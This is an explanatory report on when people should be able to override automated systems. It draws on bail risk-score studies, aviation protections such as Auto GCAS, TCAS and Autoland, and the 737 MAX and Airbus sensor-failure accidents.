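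The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which scores defendants on age and criminal history. It recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return. The officials who set bail in the county may use the scores but need not follow them, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and found that seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

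In this trial, the judge overrode the recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases where the judge saw it, or 24.5 percent, according to the counts in a preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues. In the 943 cases where the recommendation was hidden, the judge's decision differed from it 284 times, or 30.1 percent. People often cite the trial as showing that the judge went against the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases, but that figure comes from the cases where it was hidden. The gap between the two rates is small, so most of the overrides were probably decisions the judge would have made anyway.

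The tool would have set cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge set it in about 25 percent, whether or not the judge received the tool's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the tool would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, meaning bail for people who would not have committed a new crime if released on a signature. They also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, on the same facts, and it was too harsh as well.

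Whether the trial shows that the tool is worse overall depends on how bad each error is. If an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again, the judge's decisions are clearly better than the tool's. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better, so the trial does not settle the question for someone who thinks a new crime is much worse than a needless bail payment.

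### Why the two bail studies disagree

One study suggests that most judges should stop overriding and the other that the judge was right to. They differ in almost every respect except how often judges overrode:

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | 1 |
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| Tool | Built and tested locally | PSA, used in many places |
| Decision | Release or detain | Signature bond or cash bail |
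| Stricter recommendations rejected | 54% | 48% |
| More lenient recommendations rejected | 12% | 11% |
| Algorithm's cutoff in the comparison | Moved to match each judge | As its designers set it |

Whether a risk tool makes fewer errors than a judge can depend on the cutoff it uses to recommend detention. Suppose that 20 out of 100 defendants would commit a new crime if released. A judge detains 20 people, of whom 8 would have offended, and so makes 24 errors: 12 needless detentions and 12 releases that end in a crime. A tool with a strict cutoff detains 40 people, of whom 15 would have offended, and makes 30 errors. If the cutoff is moved so that the tool also detains only 20 people, of whom 11 would have offended, it makes 18 errors. The tool ranks people better than the judge does but gives worse recommendations at the strict cutoff, so a study could report either result depending on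 which cutoff it used.

Something like this may have happened in Wisconsin, where Ben-Michael and colleagues suspect the tool was set too harshly and think recalibrating it could fix the problem. A court whose judges reject half of all recommendations to detain should therefore check the cutoff before concluding that either the judges or the tool can't predict.

All the Dane County cases came from one judge over 30 months. If skill varies as much as it did in the mid-Atlantic city, that judge's results are a poor guide to how other judges would do, and the judge may have belonged to the best tenth. The two studies also measure partly different things. The trial shows whether a recommendation helps a judge, which the mid-Atlantic data can't show because every judge there saw the recommendations. A recommendation could fail to improve a judge's decisions because the judge overrides it badly.

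Other work does not settle what share of judges predict risk poorly. *Man and machine* cites an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of judges in another set of bail data make systematic mistakes about risk. This does not contradict the 90 percent figure, because the estimate is a minimum and a judge can do worse than a good algorithm without making systematic mistakes.

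### When the override changes the outcome

Two further studies bear on whether overrides work, but their results are harder to interpret than they seem. In Georgia, an algorithm recommends how closely parole officers should supervise people leaving prison, and the officers may choose a stricter or looser level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 parolees with scores near a cutoff. Officers overrode the recommendation in about a quarter of these cases. Overrides to a stricter level reduced reoffending, while those to a looser level had no significant effect.

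Assamidanov and Powell suggest that officers sometimes see what the algorithm misses. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending for anyone, in which case officers would have got the same benefit by choosing parolees at random. We could credit the officers' judgement only if we knew that the people they chose gained more from close supervision than others would have. The result for looser supervision is more useful because it suggests that the state could save officers' time without a detectable rise in crime.

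Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes the second study, also from Virginia, in which Yi-Jen Ho examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, about 14 percent of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, and almost 26 percent did if the judge jailed them instead. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But the judges may have jailed those people because they seemed riskier than their scores implied, in which case the higher figure would be evidence that the judges had useful information that the tool lacked. Jail may also have made those people more likely to reoffend. We can't determine which explanation is right from the two percentages alone, though Stevenson and Doleac's finding that incarceration reduced reoffending in Virginia counts somewhat against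 the second.

### Who gets the blame

A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain takes a personal risk, because if the person commits a crime, the file shows that the judge was warned. A judge who follows a recommendation to release can share the blame with whoever designed the system. Judges who may always override have the same formal power to reject either recommendation, but rejecting a recommendation to detain is riskier for them.

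Kentucky provides the best evidence that this matters. Judges there already had defendants' risk levels before June 2011, when a new policy began recommending against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating the risk levels stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the policy recommended nothing new. Lenient decisions rose by about half. Part of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them, so Albright estimated the effect of the recommendation itself, which was between 30 and 40 percent for defendants near the cutoff.

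Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on minor charges with no risk factors. Any judge could already see that these people were low-risk, so judges can hardly have learned anything about them from the recommendation. Albright argues that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging for the judge. The data do not rule out that judges also read it as a statement of what the state wanted.

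The effect of Virginia's scores for sex offenders fits the same idea. The state introduced them to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, but sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after the prisoner whose crimes while on release featured in attack ads in the 1988 presidential campaign.

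Judges have more to lose from a visible mistake when they face an election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges in competitive partisan races were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. This suggests that fear of blame can reduce overrides without improving decisions. But judges in the mid-Atlantic city still rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

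Anyone who lets judges override freely should therefore decide what judges see as carefully as what they may do. When a judge sees a score without a recommended action, the judge remains responsible for the choice. Adding "release recommended" can move a large share of decisions in one direction, even when the rule and the information stay the same.

### Race

Racial gaps can come from the scores, the overrides, or both. Suppose a tool recommends probation for 60 of 100 white defendants and 50 of 100 Black defendants. Judges override the tool and jail 10 of the 60 and 15 of the 50, so 50 white and 35 Black defendants get probation. The tool accounts for ten points of the 15-point gap and the judges for five, so banning overrides would narrow the gap but not close it.

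The evidence from Virginia fits this picture, though the size of the effects is uncertain. According to Tulane University, Ho's study found that judges declined recommended alternatives to jail more often for Black offenders, who received about 6 percent fewer alternatives and jail terms a month longer than similar white offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more often lenient towards white defendants with high risk scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Yet they found no evidence that adopting the tool widened the racial gap statewide, probably because judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before they had it. The gap did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores. It might also have widened slightly if judges had always followed the tool, although that result was fragile.

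In Dane County, the tool on its own would have made significantly more errors than the judge for non-white defendants, while the comparison for white defendants was unclear. The judge's freedom to override the tool probably protected non-white defendants from unnecessary cash bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also fairer, so accuracy and fairness need not conflict.

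A court can check its own records for the problem by comparing how often judges override the recommendation for Black and white defendants with the same score, counting stricter and more lenient overrides separately. Selective labels don't affect this comparison, because it needs only the recommendation and the decision. A gap would not prove bias, since the judges may know other things about the defendants, but it would show the court which overrides to ask about.

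## Limiting the pilot's power to override: collision avoidance and flight limits

A bail judge has at least a few minutes to review the file before overriding a risk score, but a pilot may have only a few seconds, and a wrong move can be fatal before anyone can correct it. Aircraft makers and regulators have therefore restricted human overrides more than courts have. Some aircraft don't respond to control inputs beyond set limits. In others, the controls keep working, but the pilot has a duty to follow the system's instructions.

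In terms of the sum r(h − m), the argument for such limits is that people who override at the last second are seldom right (h is low), while the system nearly always is (m is high). A pilot who has lost track of which way is up has no useful information that the system lacks, and the system directly measures height and speed. The argument is weaker when an alert pilot can see something the system cannot detect, or when the system is acting on false sensor data.

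### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that stops American fighter jets from flying into the ground. It predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the software rolls the jet upright, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot.

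The magazine describes a student pilot who passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. The F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor, in another jet, radioed the student to recover. The student was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the software pulled the jet out of its dive. A rule that required the pilot's consent could not have worked here.

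A conscious pilot is a harder case, because the pilot may work against the software. The developers first let pilots override the automatic recovery completely, since pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft. They changed their minds because a wrong input lasting 0.3 seconds used up hundreds of feet of extra altitude, according to Mark Skoog, who took part in the testing. He is quoted in NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, an entry in the Dutch aerospace centre's catalogue of aviation hazards.

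The loss is so large because the software waits until the last moment, which leaves almost no room for error. A jet at 600 miles per hour covers about 260 feet in 0.3 seconds, and it keeps descending while the recovery starts again. The direction of the input matters too. Pulling back moves an aircraft towards the top of its canopy, so the wings must be roughly level for the pull to lift it away from the ground. If the pilot rolls the wrong way at that moment, some of the pull turns the jet instead of lifting it, and if the jet is upside down, the pull drives it into the ground.

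The developers therefore locked out the pilot's control of roll and yaw (turning the nose left or right) during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, to the limit of what the wing can bear, turn the system off with a switch at the base of the control stick, or overpower it by pushing with 19 pounds of force. This partial override prevents small mistaken movements from defeating the recovery while still letting the pilot stop it deliberately.

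Pilots use their remaining power to override. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, describes what appears to be the same student's flight. It says the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder than the software was doing.

The system must meet three requirements, and preventing collisions ranks last:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put them in danger.
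2. **Do not interfere.** It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, fights or keeps close formation, and act only when a crash is otherwise coming.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must automatically steer the aircraft away from the ground.

This order puts other goals above preventing collisions, the system's main purpose, because fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground, and a jet that suddenly climbed out of a tight formation could hit its neighbour. Frequent false alarms would also give pilots a good reason to turn the system off. This ranking means the software must let some dangerous situations develop for longer than a cautious designer might like.

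### What the saves show

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The page is undated and its count may be out of date, since Lockheed Martin reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated Lockheed Martin's figures in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is also about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

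Counts also differ because people disagree about what a save is. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin, following another Pentagon safety office, counts only one. In one of the disputed incidents, a disoriented pilot was descending over the sea at 9,400 feet per minute when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet. The pilot recovered the jet without help and levelled off about 100 feet lower. The alert may well have saved the pilot's life, but the incident is evidence for good warnings rather than for limiting overrides.

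The other saves are strong evidence that software should be able to act without the pilot's consent, but much weaker evidence for locking the roll and yaw controls, because an unconscious pilot isn't trying to override anything. The evidence for the lockout comes from flight tests in which conscious pilots made wrong inputs and testers measured the altitude lost.

By the autumn of 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If real emergencies resemble the tests, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 550. A court or hospital that wanted to stop people overriding a risk score or a drug warning would rarely have evidence this good, because it can't repeat the same decision hundreds of times under controlled conditions.

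Even so, the system took decades to reach ordinary squadrons. It was working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme based on accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the data and found that the study he had received left out the hours flown, which were needed to work out accident rates. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too slowly or being incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical failure.

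Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no plans to put the system in airliners in the near future, although a test pilot who had worked on it predicted that year that commercial jets would soon have it. Airline pilots seldom pass out from hard turns, and a sudden 5 g pull would injure passengers, so limiting airline pilots in the same way would bring smaller benefits and larger risks.

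### Hard and soft flight limits

The two big airliner makers disagree about whether a pilot should be able to push an aircraft beyond the limits its designers consider safe. Both build fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers turn the pilot's control movements into electrical commands to the wings and tail. The computers can therefore block a command or discourage it.

Airbus chose hard limits, beginning with the A320 in 1988. While the flight computers are working normally, the aircraft won't bank more than 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5 g with its flaps up, or slow down so far that the wings stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing chose soft limits for its 777 and 787. If the pilot banks a 777 beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can use more force and keep banking. The controls also get heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall.

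In this report's terms, Airbus uses partial override and Boeing uses free override, though Boeing pilots must apply extra force to exceed a soft limit. The extra force partly serves the same purpose as requiring a reason, because resting a hand on the wheel isn't enough to exceed the limit.

Airbus's best argument for hard limits is the case of a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead. With a hard limit, the pilot can immediately pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge by feel how close the aircraft is to stalling, and may pull too little or too much.

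Boeing's best argument is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and pilots may need to risk damaging an aircraft to avoid a crash. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out of the dive at around 5 g, twice the load that the Airbus limit would allow. The forces tore pieces off the tail, but the aircraft landed and everyone survived. A hard limit might have made that recovery impossible. Airbus's supporters can also cite this case, because the 747 had neither hard limits nor limits that pilots could override, and a limit on bank might have kept it from rolling into the dive.

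The 2009 landing of an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River is just as hard to count as evidence for or against flight limits. American investigators found that the limits let the captain hold the stick back near the water without any danger of stalling, but also that the software had weakened his last commands to raise the nose.

### Why accident totals cannot settle it

Crashes in which the type of limit matters are too rare for a comparison of makers' crash rates to show reliably which type is safer. Suppose two fleets each make 30 million flights, and each has a true risk of one such crash per 10 million flights. We would expect three crashes in each fleet, but about half the time, chance alone would give one fleet at least twice as many as the other.

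The fleets also differ in age, routes, airlines and pilot training, and any of these could matter more than the limits. When a limit prevents a crash, there is usually no public record of it. We also can't observe what would have happened if a pilot at a hard limit had been able to go further. This is the selective labels problem again, caused here by a computer's refusal rather than a judge's.

Airbus publishes yearly accident statistics that show far fewer fatal losses of control in the newest generation of jets, which have flight limits, than in the generation before. As a manufacturer, Airbus has an interest in how it groups the aircraft and explains the difference. Even taken at face value, the figures aren't evidence that hard limits work better than soft ones, because the newest generation also includes Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits. At most, the figures suggest that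 some protection is better than none, and better navigation equipment and training could explain part of the improvement.

A better test would randomly assign pilots hard or soft limits in a simulator and give them all the same emergencies. But the result would depend on which emergencies the experimenters chose. A mountain appearing suddenly ahead would favour hard limits, while a dive that pilots can pull out of only by overstressing the aircraft would favour soft ones. Much of the dispute is about how common each kind of emergency is, which a simulator test can't measure.

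### Überlingen

Auto GCAS and flight limits involve one aircraft, but when two aircraft are about to collide, a pilot's override can also prevent the other crew from avoiding the collision.

Airliners carry a Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate instructions, called resolution advisories, for one crew to climb and the other to descend. The system works independently of the air traffic controller, as a last defence if the controller makes a mistake.

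On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and the other was a DHL cargo Boeing 757 with a crew of two. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the warning system. With less than a minute left, the controller noticed the danger and told the Tupolev to descend.

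Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The controller could not see these instructions and again ordered the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

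The Tupolev's crew were wrong to override an automated recommendation, but they had reasons. They had already begun to descend when the instruction to climb came, and the controller, who had radar, was urging them to keep descending. German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's own manual gave great weight to the controller's instructions. In January 2001, a Japanese airliner's crew had also followed a controller's order against TCAS. They narrowly missed another jet, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japan asked for clearer international rules, but these were not issued before the Tupolev's collision.

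In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The exception is when following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by causing a stall. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

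The rule would make sense even if controllers were right as often as TCAS. Suppose two aircraft would avoid a collision if either one climbed and the other descended. Neither choice is better in itself, and the danger is that both crews make the same one. A pilot who overrides TCAS for a plausible reason may therefore still cause a crash, because the other crew is already following the instruction TCAS coordinated with the pilot's own. Whether one crew's override is right depends on what the other crew does, so the accuracy of individual overrides, which matters in a hospital or court, can't capture this risk.

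Unlike the Auto GCAS lockout, the rule does not physically stop a pilot from disobeying. TCAS assumes that pilots will begin to respond within about five seconds, but Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, has long reported cases in which pilots respond late, too weakly or even in the wrong direction, despite the clear rule. Later TCAS software is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft moves the wrong way. Since 2009, Airbus has also offered an autopilot mode that removes the delay in responding by flying the manoeuvre automatically, although the pilot can still disconnect it.

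### A crew that chose not to override

Garmin's Autoland can take over an aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated, choose an airport, land and stop on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. More than 2,000 airplanes have it, according to the aviation news service AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026).

Garmin's Autoland system handled its first real emergency on 20 December 2025, with both pilots conscious. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the small twin-engine aircraft, which carried no passengers, lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, the emergency systems engaged automatically, and Autoland flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed safely. King Air Magazine's *Garmin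 Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes a Garmin statement calling this the first use of Autoland "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency".

The crew could have taken back control, since a pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024). The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* says that after an emergency descent, the system is also supposed to check whether the pilot is responding before it takes over. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says the pilots chose to leave Autoland engaged because they were in cloud and icing over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. It says they monitored the system throughout and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

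That explanation comes from the company that employed the pilots. According to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA confirmed only that the pilot lost contact with air traffic control and that the system was activated. If the company's account is right, the crew were free to override the system and sensibly chose not to. A single successful landing cannot show how often Autoland would fail, or whether these pilots would have done worse by hand.

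There are also clear cases in which a conscious pilot should override Autoland. According to the safety notice, Autoland does not account for other aircraft, respond to TCAS instructions, or abort a landing if something is blocking the runway. A pilot who sees a truck on the runway has information that Autoland lacks, which justifies an override. A pilot who gets a TCAS instruction to climb has a duty to disconnect Autoland and follow it. Otherwise, the other crew could be following TCAS while this aircraft does not, as happened to the 757's crew at Überlingen.

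The operator also blamed the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design for the crew's choice. Autoland broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, and the tower treated the aircraft as having no radio, although another pilot heard one of the crew speaking through an oxygen mask on the emergency frequency. A design that let the crew correct that message without giving up the automatic landing would have given the controller more accurate information and the pilots a third option.

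## When pilots must overrule faulty automation

Limits on a pilot's power to override make sense as long as the system has accurate data. If a sensor fails, the same kind of system can push a working aircraft towards the ground, and the pilot may be the only one who can stop it. In October 2018 and March 2019, the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had full authority to override the software that was pushing the nose down, and switches to do it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

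### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit higher and farther forward. The FAA (2020) explains that in some unusual manoeuvres, such as those close to a stall, the engines' size and position made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down so that the pilot had to pull harder. MCAS operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

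A single faulty part could turn this into an emergency:

1. An angle-of-attack sensor measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a high angle means that the wing may stall. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one false reading could set it off.
2. MCAS then tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds.
3. The pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which also tilted the stabilizer back. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still false, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.
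4. Each push started from wherever the stabilizer was, so the pushes added up unless the pilot fully reversed each one. The control column moves only the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabilizer, and after several pushes they were too weak to raise the nose.

Pulling back on the column stops other kinds of nose-down electric trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS. The only lasting override was a pair of cutout switches between the seats. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019), moving either switch to "cutout" disconnects both the automatic trim and the pilots' own electric trim. The crew then has to correct the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand, which is slower than using electric trim.

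### Lion Air 610: a crew that had never heard of MCAS

The day before the first crash, mechanics in Bali fitted the aircraft with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew used the cutout switches, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The crew reported some of the faults but did not mention that they had used the switches or that the stall warning had shaken the captain's control column for most of the flight.

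The crew who took over on 29 October 2018 therefore didn't know what had worked the day before. They didn't know about MCAS either, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the training. From take-off they had a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, which suggested a problem with the instruments. The first officer spent much of the flight finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which didn't cover the stabilizer.

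In a little over five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and the crew trimmed it back up each time. Then the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's corrections were too short to undo each push, and the stabilizer moved almost to its nose-down limit. The first officer was soon pulling on the column with more than 90 pounds of force, but the aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the handover.

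The crew overrode MCAS 21 times, but each override cancelled only one nose-down push. The captain may have made the fault harder to recognise by correcting it so well, because the aircraft stayed roughly level while the first officer looked for an instrument problem.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to such a malfunction within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Its simulator tests had never included repeated activations. The assumption might have been reasonable for a single activation on an otherwise quiet flight, but this crew had to find the cause while dealing with several other alarms.

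### Ethiopian 302: the right switches were not enough

The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crew. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a stabilizer that moves on its own, and Ethiopian Airlines added it to its flight manual. But regulators required only written instructions, not formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The captain had flown more than 8,000 hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer had flown 361 hours.

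On 10 March 2019, the left sensor failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. It soon read 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The same bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the order of events:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds. The captain pulls with about 90 pounds of force and then trims up for only two seconds. |
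| 05:40:22 | MCAS pushes again. The captain trims up for nine seconds. |
| 05:40:38 | At the first officer's suggestion, the crew use the cutout switches. |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabilizer does not move. |
| 05:41:56 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and says it is not working. |
| 05:43:11 | The crew have turned the electric trim back on and use it twice, briefly. |
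| 05:43:21 | MCAS pushes a fourth time, and the aircraft goes into a dive. |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end. |

The crew identified the right switches within 40 seconds, and the switches worked. But by the time the crew used them, the stabilizer was at 2.3 units, far below its take-off setting of 5.6. To keep the nose from dropping, the pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds for the next two and a half minutes. The engines stayed near take-off power, so the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Higher speed increases the force of the air on the stabilizer, which makes it harder to move with the hand wheel. The crew probably turned the electric trim back on because they had no other way to raise the nose, but this also let MCAS move the stabilizer again.

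The FAA later had Boeing test the force needed to turn the wheel and found the design acceptable up to the maximum operating speed. The Ethiopian aircraft was already flying faster than that when the first officer tried the wheel.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done. The Ethiopian bureau named repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. It also said that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash, and that the sensor had failed after something, probably a bird, knocked off its vane.

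The previous Lion Air crew's safe landing supports the NTSB's view that the cutout switches could work. A crew who slowed down and trimmed the nose back up before using the switches would probably have survived. But the Ethiopian crew had to work this out about 1,500 feet above the airfield, amid a false stall warning and ground-proximity alarms. Even if they made mistakes, a safeguard is poor if it needs so many correct steps in so little time.

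### The changes to the 737 MAX

The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made these changes:

| Original design | Revised design | Effect on the pilot's override |
|---|---|---|
| One false sensor could set off MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | The pilot seldom needs to override |
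| Releasing the trim switch let MCAS start again | MCAS acts only once each time the angle becomes too high | The pilot doesn't have to keep fighting it |
| Repeated pushes could overpower the elevators | A limit stops MCAS while the elevators still have enough effect | Pulling on the column is enough to control the aircraft |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only if the airline had bought an extra display | The alert works on every aircraft | The crew can see that a sensor may be wrong |

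In both accidents the sensors differed by far more than 5.5 degrees, so the revised MCAS would not have acted. If another fault triggered it, the pilot could control the aircraft just by pulling back on the column. Boeing describes the new limit as one "that can be overridden with the control column". Pilots instinctively pull back when the nose drops, so they no longer have to identify MCAS or find a switch to stay in the air.

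The FAA also required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. The review found a very unlikely computer fault that still needed quick action from the crew, so Boeing added a monitor that detects the fault and shuts down the false commands. Boeing added or revised eight procedures, and US airline pilots had to complete special training before flying the aircraft.

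### When comparing sensors fails

Two earlier incidents on Airbus aircraft show why comparing sensors cannot replace a usable override. Both aircraft had three sources of angle-of-attack data, one more than the 737 MAX, but false data still triggered the hard limits meant to prevent stalls.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, including very high angles of attack. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reported in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the flight computers pushed the nose down two minutes later. The other two units were working normally, but the software failed to filter out the false values. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

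The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first this seemed to do nothing. The false command ended in less than two seconds, after which the aircraft responded and the crew quickly levelled off. Soon afterwards it happened again, and they recovered the same way. They could not know whether it would happen a third time, so they diverted to Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia, and landed about an hour later. Their override saved the aircraft, but people had already been thrown about the cabin.

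Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321, was flying from Bilbao to Munich on 5 November 2014 when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors stuck during the climb. They kept giving false readings of 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. Those angles are harmless at low speed, but the faster an aircraft flies, the smaller the angle at which the software intervenes. As the A321 accelerated, that limit fell below the stuck readings, and the software responded as if the aircraft were about to stall.

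The German accident investigator BFU's *Interim Report* (2015) describes an aircraft that began to descend near 31,000 feet after the co-pilot noticed something odd about the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. The crew took about a minute to stop the descent, and the aircraft lost 4,000 feet. They then had to keep holding the stick back to stop the nose from dropping.

The flight computers had already rejected the one air data unit with a working sensor because it disagreed with the other two. The crew solved the problem by turning off one of those two. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* explains that with only one unit left, the computers switched to a simpler mode without the stall protection. The crew no longer had to hold the nose up and continued safely to Munich.

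The Lufthansa crew could override the protection completely, but only indirectly, by using a switch for an air data unit. A pilot could not tell from the switch itself that it would turn off a limit on the stick. A month later, Airbus warned all A320-family operators that stuck sensors could cause this problem. The crew's altitude also gave them time to experiment, whereas the Ethiopian crew were far less than 4,000 feet above the airfield when they used the cutout switches.

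### A pilot and an autopilot pulling in opposite directions

On China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya on 26 April 1994, the autopilot worked as designed and no sensor failed. The crew could have disconnected the autopilot with a button but tried to overpower it instead.

At about 1,070 feet, the first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered the "go-around" mode, which abandons the landing and climbs away. The engines sped up, and the aircraft rose above its path to the runway. The crew then turned on the autopilot with this mode still active, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). The captain wanted to continue the landing and told the first officer to push the nose down.

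The first officer used the control wheel to lower the nose with the elevators, while the autopilot tilted the stabilizer to raise it. For a while the two roughly cancelled out, so the aircraft flew more or less normally as its stabilizer moved to the full nose-up position. The commission found that the crew continued the approach without knowing this.

The autopilot stayed connected for about 40 seconds after the captain noticed the go-around mode, according to RVS's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling added engine power, which pushes the nose up further on an aircraft with engines under its wings. When the first officer stopped pushing and the captain took over, nothing balanced the stabilizer. The nose rose steeply, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

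Sharing control was worse than leaving it to either the crew or the autopilot, since either could probably have flown the aircraft safely alone. The crew could have let the autopilot climb away and then come round for another landing, or disconnected it early and landed by hand.

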